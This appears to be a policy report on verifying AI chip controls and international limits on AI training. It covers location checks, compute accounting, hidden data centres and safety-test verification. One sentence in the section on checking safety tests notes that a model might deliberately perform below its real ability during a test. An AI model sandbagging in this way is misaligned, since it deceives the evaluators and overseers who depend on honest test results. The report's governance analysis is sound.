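China has treated tracking as a possible security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip. The US Congress was then considering a location requirement for exported chips, and Transformer suggested that this proposal had fuelled China's concerns. Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

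Supporters of location checks reply that the checks involve neither. The chip only proves its identity, and the landmark gains no control over it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes a clause saying that nobody may interpret the text as requiring a kill switch. The fund presents this clause as a ban on kill switches, but a law that doesn't require them can still allow them.

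Some researchers want more than location checks. IAPS's study mentions that regulators might one day remotely lock chips found in forbidden places. The chip that Rajaraman and colleagues propose would stop computing whenever it failed to renew its permission. Chinese officials who read these papers have good reason to worry about what a later version of the tracker might do, even if the first version only replies to a timed query.

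Customers' privacy is easier to protect. Timing a chip's reply doesn't reveal its exact position or the data it processes. Fleet Intelligence collects more information, and auditing a cloud provider gives outsiders access to its billing records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting such audits to large customers in high-risk places.

BIS also has too few people to visit many sites. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. They would leave routine checks to exporters and accredited auditors, and have inspectors visit when a cheaper check finds something odd or an export is especially risky. The accreditation system for this doesn't exist yet, and it would have to keep auditors independent of the exporters, who would have little reason to choose a strict auditor.

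Chipmakers also fear that foreign customers will avoid chips that report to the United States and eventually buy from Huawei instead. This seems less urgent now that Nvidia itself requires tracking and has more buyers than chips. Some customers may welcome tracking if it gets them a licence. Richard Rudometkin, who runs global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, worried that the November rule would slow business with honest customers, but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

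### From a condition of sale to an agreement

American companies and officials can insist on these checks because buyers want more chips. Nvidia can require a Malaysian cloud company to install its software, but it can't require Huawei to put a cryptographic key in its Ascend chips or a Chinese data centre to respond to a landmark server in Singapore. China would have to consent to every check on its own chips under an agreement, and it would presumably demand the same access to American chips.

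Random returns would need few changes to work in both directions. Each government could pick serial numbers at random from the other's list, and the chips could go to a neutral laboratory instead of an American embassy. The sampling arithmetic is the same for a Huawei Ascend as for an Nvidia H100, as long as the list is complete.

Location checks would have to be more precise for an agreement than for export controls. Enforcing an export control often only requires knowing that a chip is outside China, but inspectors verifying an agreement might need to know whether it is at its declared site inside China. A radius of 300 km can't distinguish two data centres in the same province, so the landmarks would have to be close to the site, on Chinese soil, and trusted by both governments.

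The two governments would also have to trust each chip's cryptographic keys. The manufacturer normally installs these, so Washington would be relying on Huawei and Beijing on Nvidia. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes identifying a chip by its physical characteristics instead, which avoids this problem but gives weaker guarantees. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate security processor that both sides trust, sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip. They estimate that it would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. In one version, the chip would destroy itself if anyone tampered with the enclosure. China has accused Nvidia of hiding a similar feature in the H20.

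Ansari proposes a less demanding standard, borrowed from nuclear inspections, that only requires equipment to show when someone has tampered with it. China could accept a tamper-evident seal without giving anyone the power to switch off its chips, and a broken seal would give the other side grounds to request a visit.

Washington could also make location checks a condition of selling chips to China, which would bring some checks into Chinese data centres without a treaty. But Beijing has already turned away most of the H200s it could have had, and the condition would cover fewer of China's chips as the country relies more on Huawei.

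## How could large AI training runs in a rival state be verified?

A chip that never leaves its declared site can still be used in a forbidden training run. To find out whether it has been, inspectors need a rule that both governments would apply in the same way, such as one based on the number of FLOP in a training run. This is a crude measure of danger, but inspectors can check it. They could not apply a rule like "Do not build dangerous AI", because nobody can reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do.

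### A limit in numbers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by the American institute MIRI, shows what such rules might look like:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers must report it in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
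| Training a model with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model older than the agreement | Banned |
| Connecting or housing together chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Allowed only at declared sites under continuous inspection |

Governments would have 120 days to register their chip clusters and would then update the register at least every 90 days. The United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body that runs the inspections.

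These limits are very low by current standards. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed maximum, and MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. The draft would stop the leading developers in both countries from training larger models, whereas the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only gives them extra duties. MIRI chose a low number partly because algorithms improve each year, letting developers do more with the same computing power. Negotiators could keep the draft's structure and choose a higher number.

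A fairly small cluster could break the draft's limit. Take the 750 H100s or so that a foreign data centre can rent to a Chinese company under the American rule of November 2026 before its supplier needs a licence. In 90 days, at 40 per cent of their top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they could perform

750 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

They would pass 10²⁴ FLOP after 39 days. The American limit for rentals is nearly 50 times the draft's limit for undeclared clusters. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, working on 8-bit numbers at half their top speed, would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A developer with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore break the ban only very slowly.

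The middle band would create a lot of work for inspectors. The same 750 chips could perform 10²² operations in less than ten hours, so one modest data centre could start two training runs a day, each needing an American and a Chinese signature. The inspectors would have to delay ordinary research or approve runs in bulk. The draft allows exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, which would reduce the workload somewhat.

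### Accounting for chip-hours

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four claims that inspectors must check: the declared work took place as described, it obeyed the rules, the known data centres did no other work, and no hidden data centres exist. A state that wants to cheat will do so on whichever claim is hardest to check. The next section covers hidden data centres, which are a large problem of their own. At a known site, inspectors work much as auditors would. They add up how much work the chips could have done and subtract the work they have verified, to find how much is unaccounted for.

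An H100 at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP) an hour, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so the operator could complete the forbidden run using 3.3 per cent of them.

| Limit on a training run | Chip-hours needed | Share of 90 days at a site with 10,000 H100s | Share of 90 days at a site with 100,000 H100s |
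|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.7 million | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 million | 33% | 3.3% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | more than the site can do | 33% |

Inspectors at the smaller site would have to account for about 97 per cent of the chips' time to enforce a limit of 10²⁴. That is hard even with an honest operator, because nobody knows exactly how efficiently the chips worked. If an operator reports that they ran at 40 per cent of top speed when they reached 42 per cent, the chips did 5 per cent more work than reported, which is enough for the forbidden run. The same error would hardly matter for a limit of 10²⁶.

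Much of the apparent disagreement about whether verification is feasible comes from differences in the size of the training run to be detected. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, since smaller violations can fall within the margin of error. MIRI wants to stop runs that 325 H100s could complete in about three months. A higher limit is much easier to check, but it also lets developers build more capable models.

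### What a state can learn with little consent

The table arranges the possible evidence roughly by how much the inspected state has to allow.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it exposes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power use and intelligence | That a large data centre exists and is running | Location and approximate size; intelligence may reveal far more | In use |
| Declarations checked against chip production | Whether declared chips add up to those made | Chip stocks, owners and factory output | Trade records exist; an international register is a proposal |
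| Inspectors and cameras | Which chips are present and switched on | Building layout and equipment | Methods exist |
| Power and network measurements at the site | Signs of training, or a record of data going in and out | Patterns of activity | Basic meters exist; stronger devices are prototypes or designs |
| Repeating samples of the work | Whether the chips did what the operator declared | Code, data and weights, unless a secure facility protects them | Research methods |
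| Security features inside chips | Which program ran, or how many operations a chip performed | Potentially everything the chip does | Some features on sale; reliable treaty meters are a proposal |

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts. That is enough electricity for about 10,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in three days. The cluster of 750 H100s would use less than one megawatt. Satellites could therefore find a site able to break the draft's limit many times over, but they could not show whether it had done so, and they might miss a smaller site that had broken the limit.

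It can also be hard to identify AI training from electricity records, because climate simulations and financial modelling use a lot of power for a long time too. Ansari found no published study of how often power measurements would lead inspectors to mistake such work for AI training. Inspectors can still use the records to catch a false declaration, since a data centre that its operator declares idle should not be drawing ten megawatts.

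Intelligence agencies may learn what a developer is training from its staff or computers. But a government may be unable to share this evidence without revealing its source. Baker and colleagues also regard intelligence as more adversarial than other methods and hard for other parties to verify. Intelligence could prompt an inspection more easily than it could prove a breach.

With a little more cooperation, governments could compare their declarations with the number of chips factories have made. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored site. Chipmaking is so concentrated that few companies would need inspectors. Only three make high-bandwidth memory, for example. Existing chips are harder to follow. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but inspectors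 would still have to find out where each owner keeps them.

China would have to open the factories that make Huawei's chips to foreign inspectors, who would then learn how many working chips those factories produce. That figure matters to American officials who are deciding whether their controls on chipmaking equipment work. MIRI's draft would stop production at any factory that the parties couldn't monitor, so China would lose its own chip supply if it refused. Beijing probably wouldn't accept inspections unless American suppliers faced equally intrusive ones.

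### What inspectors could do on the first day

Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host state let them in. Inspectors could also check how cables connect the machines. But an inspector who finds 10,000 H100 chips running still doesn't know whether they are running an existing model for customers or training a new one.

Under the draft, if the inspectors can't rule out forbidden work, the operator must switch the chips off and let them confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think inspectors could control declared chips even if the more delicate methods failed. They assess only technical feasibility, though, and leave sovereignty aside. A state that has decided to cheat could lock the inspectors out. An obvious breach is better for the other parties than a hidden one, but the chips would still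 be running.

Governments sometimes let a business operate only while inspectors are present. MIRI gives the example of American slaughterhouses, which must have federal inspection staff on site. An AI company would lose far more from a day with its chips off than a slaughterhouse would from a day's closure, so it would press its government hard to replace the shutdown rule with a less drastic one.

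Inspectors could also interview the staff who run the machines or rely on protected whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues count both among the methods that need little new technology. Their success would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal those people were. A state could limit knowledge of a secret run on 325 chips to a small, carefully chosen team. An engineer in an authoritarian state would also take an enormous risk by reporting a breach to foreigners, so a promise of protection administered by the engineer's own government may be worth very little.

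### Measuring the work from outside

Some measurements can distinguish training from other work without giving inspectors the code. Ansari describes programs that recognised AI training from power use, network traffic and how busy the chips were, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against an operator who disguises training as something else.

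Even with 95 per cent accuracy, the program can raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. If a data centre carries out 1,000 jobs, of which ten are forbidden, and the program classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly, it will probably flag nine or ten forbidden jobs and about 50 permitted ones. About five out of six alarms would be false, so inspectors would need another way to investigate each alarm.

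Inspectors could make training difficult instead of trying to recognise it. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights, which requires very fast connections, while a finished model can answer questions in text over much slower ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between them. They think this would need only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code.

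But a group of 128 H100s could still perform 10²⁴ operations by itself in less than eight months. The connection limit would therefore have to be combined with smaller groups or regular checks of what each group was doing. Developers are also learning to train models over slow connections. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet speeds. These models are much smaller than DeepSeek's V4, but they suggest that a treaty relying mainly on slow cables might not work.

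The connection between a data centre and the outside world is another place to measure. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that records everything passing through it without letting inspectors read it. The record uses hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a piece of data; changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it. The gateway would work in three steps:

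1. It removes places where the operator could hide a message, such as unused parts of an address label or tiny variations in timing.
2. It calculates a hash of each piece of data and sends only the hash to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later choose hashes at random. The operator must deliver the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them against the declared work.

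A passive splitter copies the light in the optical fibre, so the operator can see that the inspectors receive only hashes. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway uses. As a result, neither side has to trust a processor the other made. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

The sampling calculation is the same as for random chip returns. If the operator has misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. But stolen model weights could be a much smaller share of the traffic. A 1,000-gigabyte model would pass through a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds, or about 0.001 per cent of 90 days. If the connection were busy throughout, the same 3,200 checks would have only about a 3 per cent chance of detecting the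 theft. For a 95 per cent chance, the inspectors would need around 300,000 checks, or other evidence of where to look.

The gateway also can't stop anyone from training a model inside the data centre. It does make the model harder to take out, as long as guards and cameras prevent people from carrying it out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues plan another design that would record the traffic between chips and reveal more about the training.

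### Repeating part of the work

Repeating some of the calculations would give inspectors the strongest evidence of what the chips did. During training, the developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record which data it used between them. It would give the inspectors a hash of each copy, so that it couldn't change the record later. The inspectors would pick an interval, start from the copy saved at its start, repeat the training with the declared data and check whether they got the next copy. Ansari traces this method to work on "proof of learning" and judges that it still needs research and development.

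Inspectors would only have to repeat a small sample. To hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the site with 10,000 H100s, the operator would have to give a false account of about 3.3 per cent of the chips' time. Suppose that the inspectors divide the declared work into blocks of 100 chips working for an hour. If they choose 90 blocks at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false one:

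1 − (1 − 0.033)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.95

A checking centre with 100 H100s could repeat all 90 blocks in less than four days, so the cost of computing power is not the main obstacle, at least for work that inspectors can divide into such small blocks.

Inspectors who repeat a declared calculation have difficulty deciding whether the results match, because AI chips can give slightly different results when they perform the same work twice. Inspectors must therefore tolerate small differences, and a cheat can hide information in them. An operator might also declare a deliberately inefficient program, get the declared result with a faster one, and use the time saved for secret training. Baker and colleagues list both detecting such tricks and estimating a program's best possible efficiency among the unsolved research problems.

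Repeating the work also requires the developer's data and weights, which the developer probably considers its most valuable secrets. The checking centre would have to be secure enough for an American company to send its weights there while Chinese inspectors were using it, and for a Chinese company to do the same while American inspectors were there. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order".

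### Evidence from inside the chip

If chips could reliably report their own work, inspectors wouldn't have to infer it from electricity use or network traffic. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a treaty because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and an operator can access them through the chip's built-in software.

Ansari also describes a proposed meter made of up to 10,000 small security circuits spread across a chip. Each circuit would have an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and would stop part of the chip when the allowance ran out. The circuits would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors, and would be hard to remove because there are so many. But whoever renewed the allowances could also refuse to, so Beijing would probably see the meter as a kill switch.

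The H100 can also run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip then signs a statement about which program it ran. This feature, called confidential computing, would let a developer prove something about its work without revealing the code. Frontier training uses thousands of chips at once, and Ansari reported in April 2026 that the feature didn't yet cover work spread across several AI chips, although Nvidia had suggested that a later generation would.

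Researchers have repeatedly broken into similar protected areas on Intel's processors. A state would have more resources than those researchers and could take the chips apart in its own laboratories. Ansari would therefore settle for equipment that shows when it has been tampered with, though this wouldn't stop a state that was willing to be caught.

Imperfect kinds of evidence might be convincing together. Baker and colleagues list six largely independent layers: chip features, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If three independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret run, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 88 per cent (1 − 0.5³ ≈ 0.88). A chance that high would greatly reduce the penalty needed to deter cheating. But the layers may fail together. For example, if a false register leaves out a building,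 that building will have no sensors or taps.

### Proving compliance without revealing the model

Giving inspectors more access makes each of these methods more reliable but less acceptable to the state being inspected. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a machine analyse the secret data and report only its conclusion to people. The machine would be in a neutral data centre built and guarded by both governments.

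Suppose China wants to show that ByteDance didn't exceed a training limit. ByteDance's data centre would produce hashes of its code, data and weights as it ran. ByteDance would later send encrypted copies of the originals to the neutral centre. The centre would confirm that they matched the hashes, run the agreed checks and tell the American inspectors whether ByteDance had complied, without ever showing them the weights.

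Restricting inspectors to yes-or-no answers also limits how much they could steal. Each answer contains at most one bit of information, while a model with a trillion one-byte parameters contains eight trillion bits, so a thousand answers could reveal almost none of the weights. They could still reveal something valuable, such as whether a model was trained on a particular military dataset, so the two governments would have to approve the questions as well as count the answers.

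This creates a conflict over who writes the tests. The United States would want to keep some of them secret so that Chinese developers couldn't prepare for them, but China would want to read the test code to make sure it wasn't being used to spy. Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations" to check that a secret test does what its owner claims, but they concede that these may never be perfect.

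Both sides also have to trust the equipment. Nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore prefer simpler devices outside the AI chip, which the two governments could make together in an older kind of factory. The gateway by Cankaya and colleagues avoids some of this problem by letting each side watch the other's processor, but its secure checking facility would still need hardware that both sides trusted.

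The location of the neutral centre is also a problem. If it were in the United States, Beijing could lose access during a crisis, and Washington would have the same worry about a site in China. A state with ties to both, such as Kazakhstan, might host it, but the two governments would then have to protect the world's most valuable models from the host as well as from each other. Harack and colleagues suggest introducing checks gradually or delaying them until the information is less sensitive. Delay is risky because a developer with 750 H100s could exceed the draft's training limit twice in 90 days. Inspectors who came at the end of that period might prove a breach only after the developer had copied the model.

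### How long would it take to be ready?

The main studies agree that people could begin inspecting sites long before machines could verify everything that happens there, but they differ more on when the machines would be ready.

| Study | What could be ready soon | What would take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections, immediately | Less than two years to design and test one type of security processor, followed by fitting it to existing chips |
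| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence | Chip features and outside devices, which states could probably evade until research makes substantial progress |
| Harack and colleagues | Some devices outside the chip, perhaps within months | Rules on data-centre computing, which they consider unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| Ansari | Inspections, cloud records and basic power monitoring | Chip meters: 18 months to four years of development, then four years to spread |
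| MIRI's draft agreement | Continuous inspection by people | Secure chip features: two to five years of development, then one to two years to fit them to chips that inspectors already track |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Ansari and MIRI both rely on an earlier study by Onni Aarne and colleagues, but MIRI uses the study's estimate for protection against capable states that cheat secretly. MIRI also hopes to add equipment to existing chips, which is faster than waiting for new chips to replace them. Harack and colleagues base their figure of several months on simple devices outside the chip, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how hard these would be to install on a large scale.

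The main disagreement is about how much a state could trust the simpler devices. Harack and colleagues think these devices might support a full verification system without any new chip features. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to tell from outside what a chip is doing when a state is trying to disguise it. The evidence so far favours Scher and Thiergart's more cautious view, because the successful tests involved cooperative operators and the gateway is still a design. Amodo's one-rack pilot is a step towards practical evidence. A trial in which one team tried to hide a training run and another tried to find it would be far more informative than another list of possible methods.

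Scientists from rival states have at least discussed the problem together. Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 dialogue in Venice where participants drew attention to the need for verification. The participants included Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan from China, and Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from Western countries. But for Chinese officials to trust a verification device, Chinese engineers would probably have to help design it and try to break it.

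### Checking safety tests

An agreement could require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities instead of limiting the models' size. Before offering a model to millions of people, for example, a company might have to show that the model can't help someone make a biological weapon. This would restrict harmless models less, but inspectors would need answers to more questions.

The parties would first have to know that the developer had submitted the right model, because a company could send a weaker one for testing and release a stronger one. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the code and weights in the test with those the company trains or offers to users. A hash could do this without revealing the weights, but it would change with even a tiny adjustment to the model, so the parties would have to agree which updates needed a new test. The comparison would also have to continue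 after release, because someone with the weights can train away a model's safeguards.

Testing a company's public chatbot from abroad would avoid many of the arguments about access. Baker and colleagues point out that such tests would reveal nothing about a model the company uses only internally. A dishonest company might also recognise the testers from their questions or internet addresses and show them a safer model.

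A model could pass a perfectly secure test and still be dangerous. It might perform below its real ability during the test, or show a dangerous ability only when someone combines it with other tools. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier study, AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. A training limit doesn't depend on such tests because inspectors only need to count operations, though a model below the limit may be dangerous too.

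The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected from the US-China dialogue would not require any of these verification measures, because each government could test its own companies' models and keep the results private. The exchange would help both sides develop tests that they might later accept from each other, but neither would learn whether the other had used them.

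## What could a verification system miss?

Inspectors can check only the chips they know about. A state could probably hide thousands of chips, but would struggle to hide hundreds of thousands. Even a perfect record of a state's computing would leave out some of what the state can do with AI, and a full count of its chips would not show whether its army lets AI choose targets.

### Chips outside the count

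An agreement would probably begin with each state declaring its chips and the others comparing the declaration with sales records. Those records usually identify the buyer but don't show where the chips went afterwards. Epoch AI has traced most of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has located only 15 per cent of the total in specific buildings. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million chips to be unaccounted for worldwide, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

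*Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay, gives a lower figure. It summarises a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China jointly supervise the world's AI chips. The group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 untraced worldwide. China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so if it hid 1.5 per cent of them, it would be hiding about 30,000.

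The hidden share could be higher because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equals about 3 per cent of the world's computing power. Beijing could probably find most of those chips if it wanted to, but foreign inspectors would have no reliable sales record to compare with its declaration. A promise not to prosecute anyone over a declared chip would be an easy way to get more of them counted.

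If the paperwork fails to reveal a site, inspectors have to look for the building. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites of different sizes with the time each would need for a forbidden training run if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
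| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers that look out of place on a small building | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large industrial site | 7 hours | 29 days |

Consider the site with 10,000 H100s. At the mid-2025 price in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, about $500,000 for 16 chips, the chips would cost a little over $300 million, which many governments could afford. Together they would perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take

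10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 290 days

The site would draw roughly 10 to 15 megawatts, depending on how much power went to cooling and other equipment. Some American cryptocurrency mines draw up to 500 megawatts.

A site of this size is near the limit of what satellites can find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images for data centres. It recognised every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four, all between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. But this is a single study, and nobody had tried to hide those buildings. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be hard to hide.

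How soon inspectors would find a hidden data centre is even less certain. According to MIRI's draft, governments would locate large data centres within days or weeks. Finding smaller ones would depend on the host country's authorities working with the inspectors, which won't help if those authorities are hiding the site. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

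Suppose all methods together had a 10 per cent chance of exposing the site in any month. The chance of exposing it during the 290-day run would be about 64 per cent. A site with 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days, so inspectors would need a much higher monthly chance to do as well. They would have some extra time, though, because they could also notice the site being built.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to improve those odds, including visits to suspicious sites, checks for hidden rooms in declared ones, and records from companies that supply specialised data-centre equipment. If governments also tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock couldn't grow, but it would still be large enough for a forbidden run under most of the limits researchers have proposed. Those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and only a run at the highest limit would take 10,000 hidden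 chips years to complete.

### A fixed limit gets weaker

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If their methods become three times as efficient each year, a limit set in FLOP will permit 27 times as much effective training after three years. The model that took 10,000 hidden H100s 290 days would then take them 11 days, or about 370 H100s could train it in 290 days using less than half a megawatt. Satellites can usually find the larger site, but the smaller one would look like any other commercial building.

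The rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of a halving about every eight months came with a range of 5 to 14 months.

| Compute needed halves every | Gain in one year | Gain in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | about 150 times |

Negotiators could perhaps leave a limit unchanged for a few years at the slow end of this range, but at the fast end they would need to revise it almost as soon as they had agreed on it. The estimate covers only the main training of language models up to 2023, so it leaves out later advances in how developers improve a model after that training.

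The parties could lower the limit on a schedule, but they would then have to monitor many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Lowering the size cutoff a hundredfold would therefore multiply the number of sites to check by roughly 8 to 90. Domestic regulators are under pressure to raise their thresholds instead. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because ordinary models keep growing. A treaty that adopted such a threshold would become easier to evade each time regulators raised it.

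Governments could instead try to slow the search for better methods. *Introducing Plan A* mentions some easy measures that would help somewhat, but warns that stopping progress altogether might require interventions that look authoritarian. Koopmanschap and Barten's list of existing proposals includes monitoring where AI researchers work. Winning support for this would be hard in the United States, and in China it would give the state another reason to watch its scientists.

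### Work that isn't one large training run

A treaty that regulates single large training runs is easiest to apply to a single large cluster. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on such runs would push cheats towards training spread over many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. Sites with 500 H100s each would be even harder to detect. Twenty of them would match the total speed of the cluster in the example above, though slow connections between sites would still limit the size of the model they could train together.

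A developer could also split a training run across sites in different countries. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, treats this as an accounting problem, because somebody has to add up the parts of the run carried out by several companies in several jurisdictions. If a Chinese developer used clusters in Malaysia and Kazakhstan, each government could truthfully report that no run above the limit had taken place on its territory. An agreement would have to include the hosts and require them to report customers' smaller jobs too.

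For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for suspicious buildings. Baker and colleagues add that whistleblowers and records of each chip's handling could still work when training is spread out. A state with 20 secret sites would also have to rely on more people to keep the secret.

A verification system could also miss reinforcement learning, in which a trained model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the approaches that succeed. Much of the computing power goes on generating attempts, which looks like the ordinary running of a model, and many separate machines can share the work. Of the four proposals with numerical limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only MIRI's draft sets a numerical limit on such further training, at 10²³ FLOP, though another requires a licence for changes that make a model more capable. The 10,000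 hidden H100s would reach MIRI's limit in seven hours, so to enforce it, inspectors would need to sample the work itself rather than look for a site that had been busy for months.

A developer can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or running many copies. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of one. At 10 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s could run about 100,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. A state could use these copies for hacking or weapons research without training anything. Daley notes that extra computing during use can add abilities without another training run, and concludes that training compute is a useful warning sign for now but not a permanent measure.

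Limits on use would close part of this gap, but they would be hard to verify. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a model. They would do this by keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and watching it closely. This might work for a handful of frontier models, but it can't work for a model whose weights are already on thousands of private machines.

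### Stolen weights, new ideas and military use

A state that steals model weights or downloads published ones can skip the training run that inspectors are looking for. It then needs only enough chips to run the model, and one server may be enough. The size of this gap depends on how capable the best available weights are, so it can't be estimated by counting chips. Better security and the monitored data connections described earlier would make theft harder. Weights can't be effectively controlled once they are published, so an agreement would have to include the companies that release models, many of which are Chinese.

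New ideas leave even less evidence. A researcher can carry a better training method abroad in her head, and a state can learn a lot from a rival's published work and products. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader that initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. Gan derived that share from assumptions about how quickly the follower would catch up, rather than measuring it. If it is even roughly right, a leader could slow a rival more by keeping its methods secret than by hiding its chips, but secrecy would conflict with the openness that inspectors need.

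Military use is the hardest case to verify. The same chips can be used to train a commercial model, sort satellite images or plan an attack, and their electricity use may look much the same for each task. Governments would probably ask to exempt their military data centres from inspection. A state could then carry out a forbidden training run in an exempt building, so an exemption would be safe only if the parties capped the number of chips inside and could count them.

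The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 is about who makes a decision, which counting chips can't reveal. The AI software might run on a single server in a vehicle. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or what counts as a "major" military action. Suppose that China launched a missile and said an officer had approved it. The United States would see the missile but couldn't tell whether the officer had approved the launch. Even with a genuine log naming the officer, it couldn't tell whether he had examined the target.

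The two governments could still make the promise less empty by exchanging their written rules on who must approve which kinds of attack, defining "major", and agreeing to explain an incident afterwards. An officer who had described his procedures to the other side might find it more awkward to ignore them. But none of this would expose a deliberate violation, and military planners on both sides would have to assume that one was possible.

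### False alarms

Besides overlooking violations, inspectors can accuse a state that has done nothing wrong. A site that draws ten megawatts day and night may be a data centre, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, and large hospitals and universities use power in a similar pattern. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

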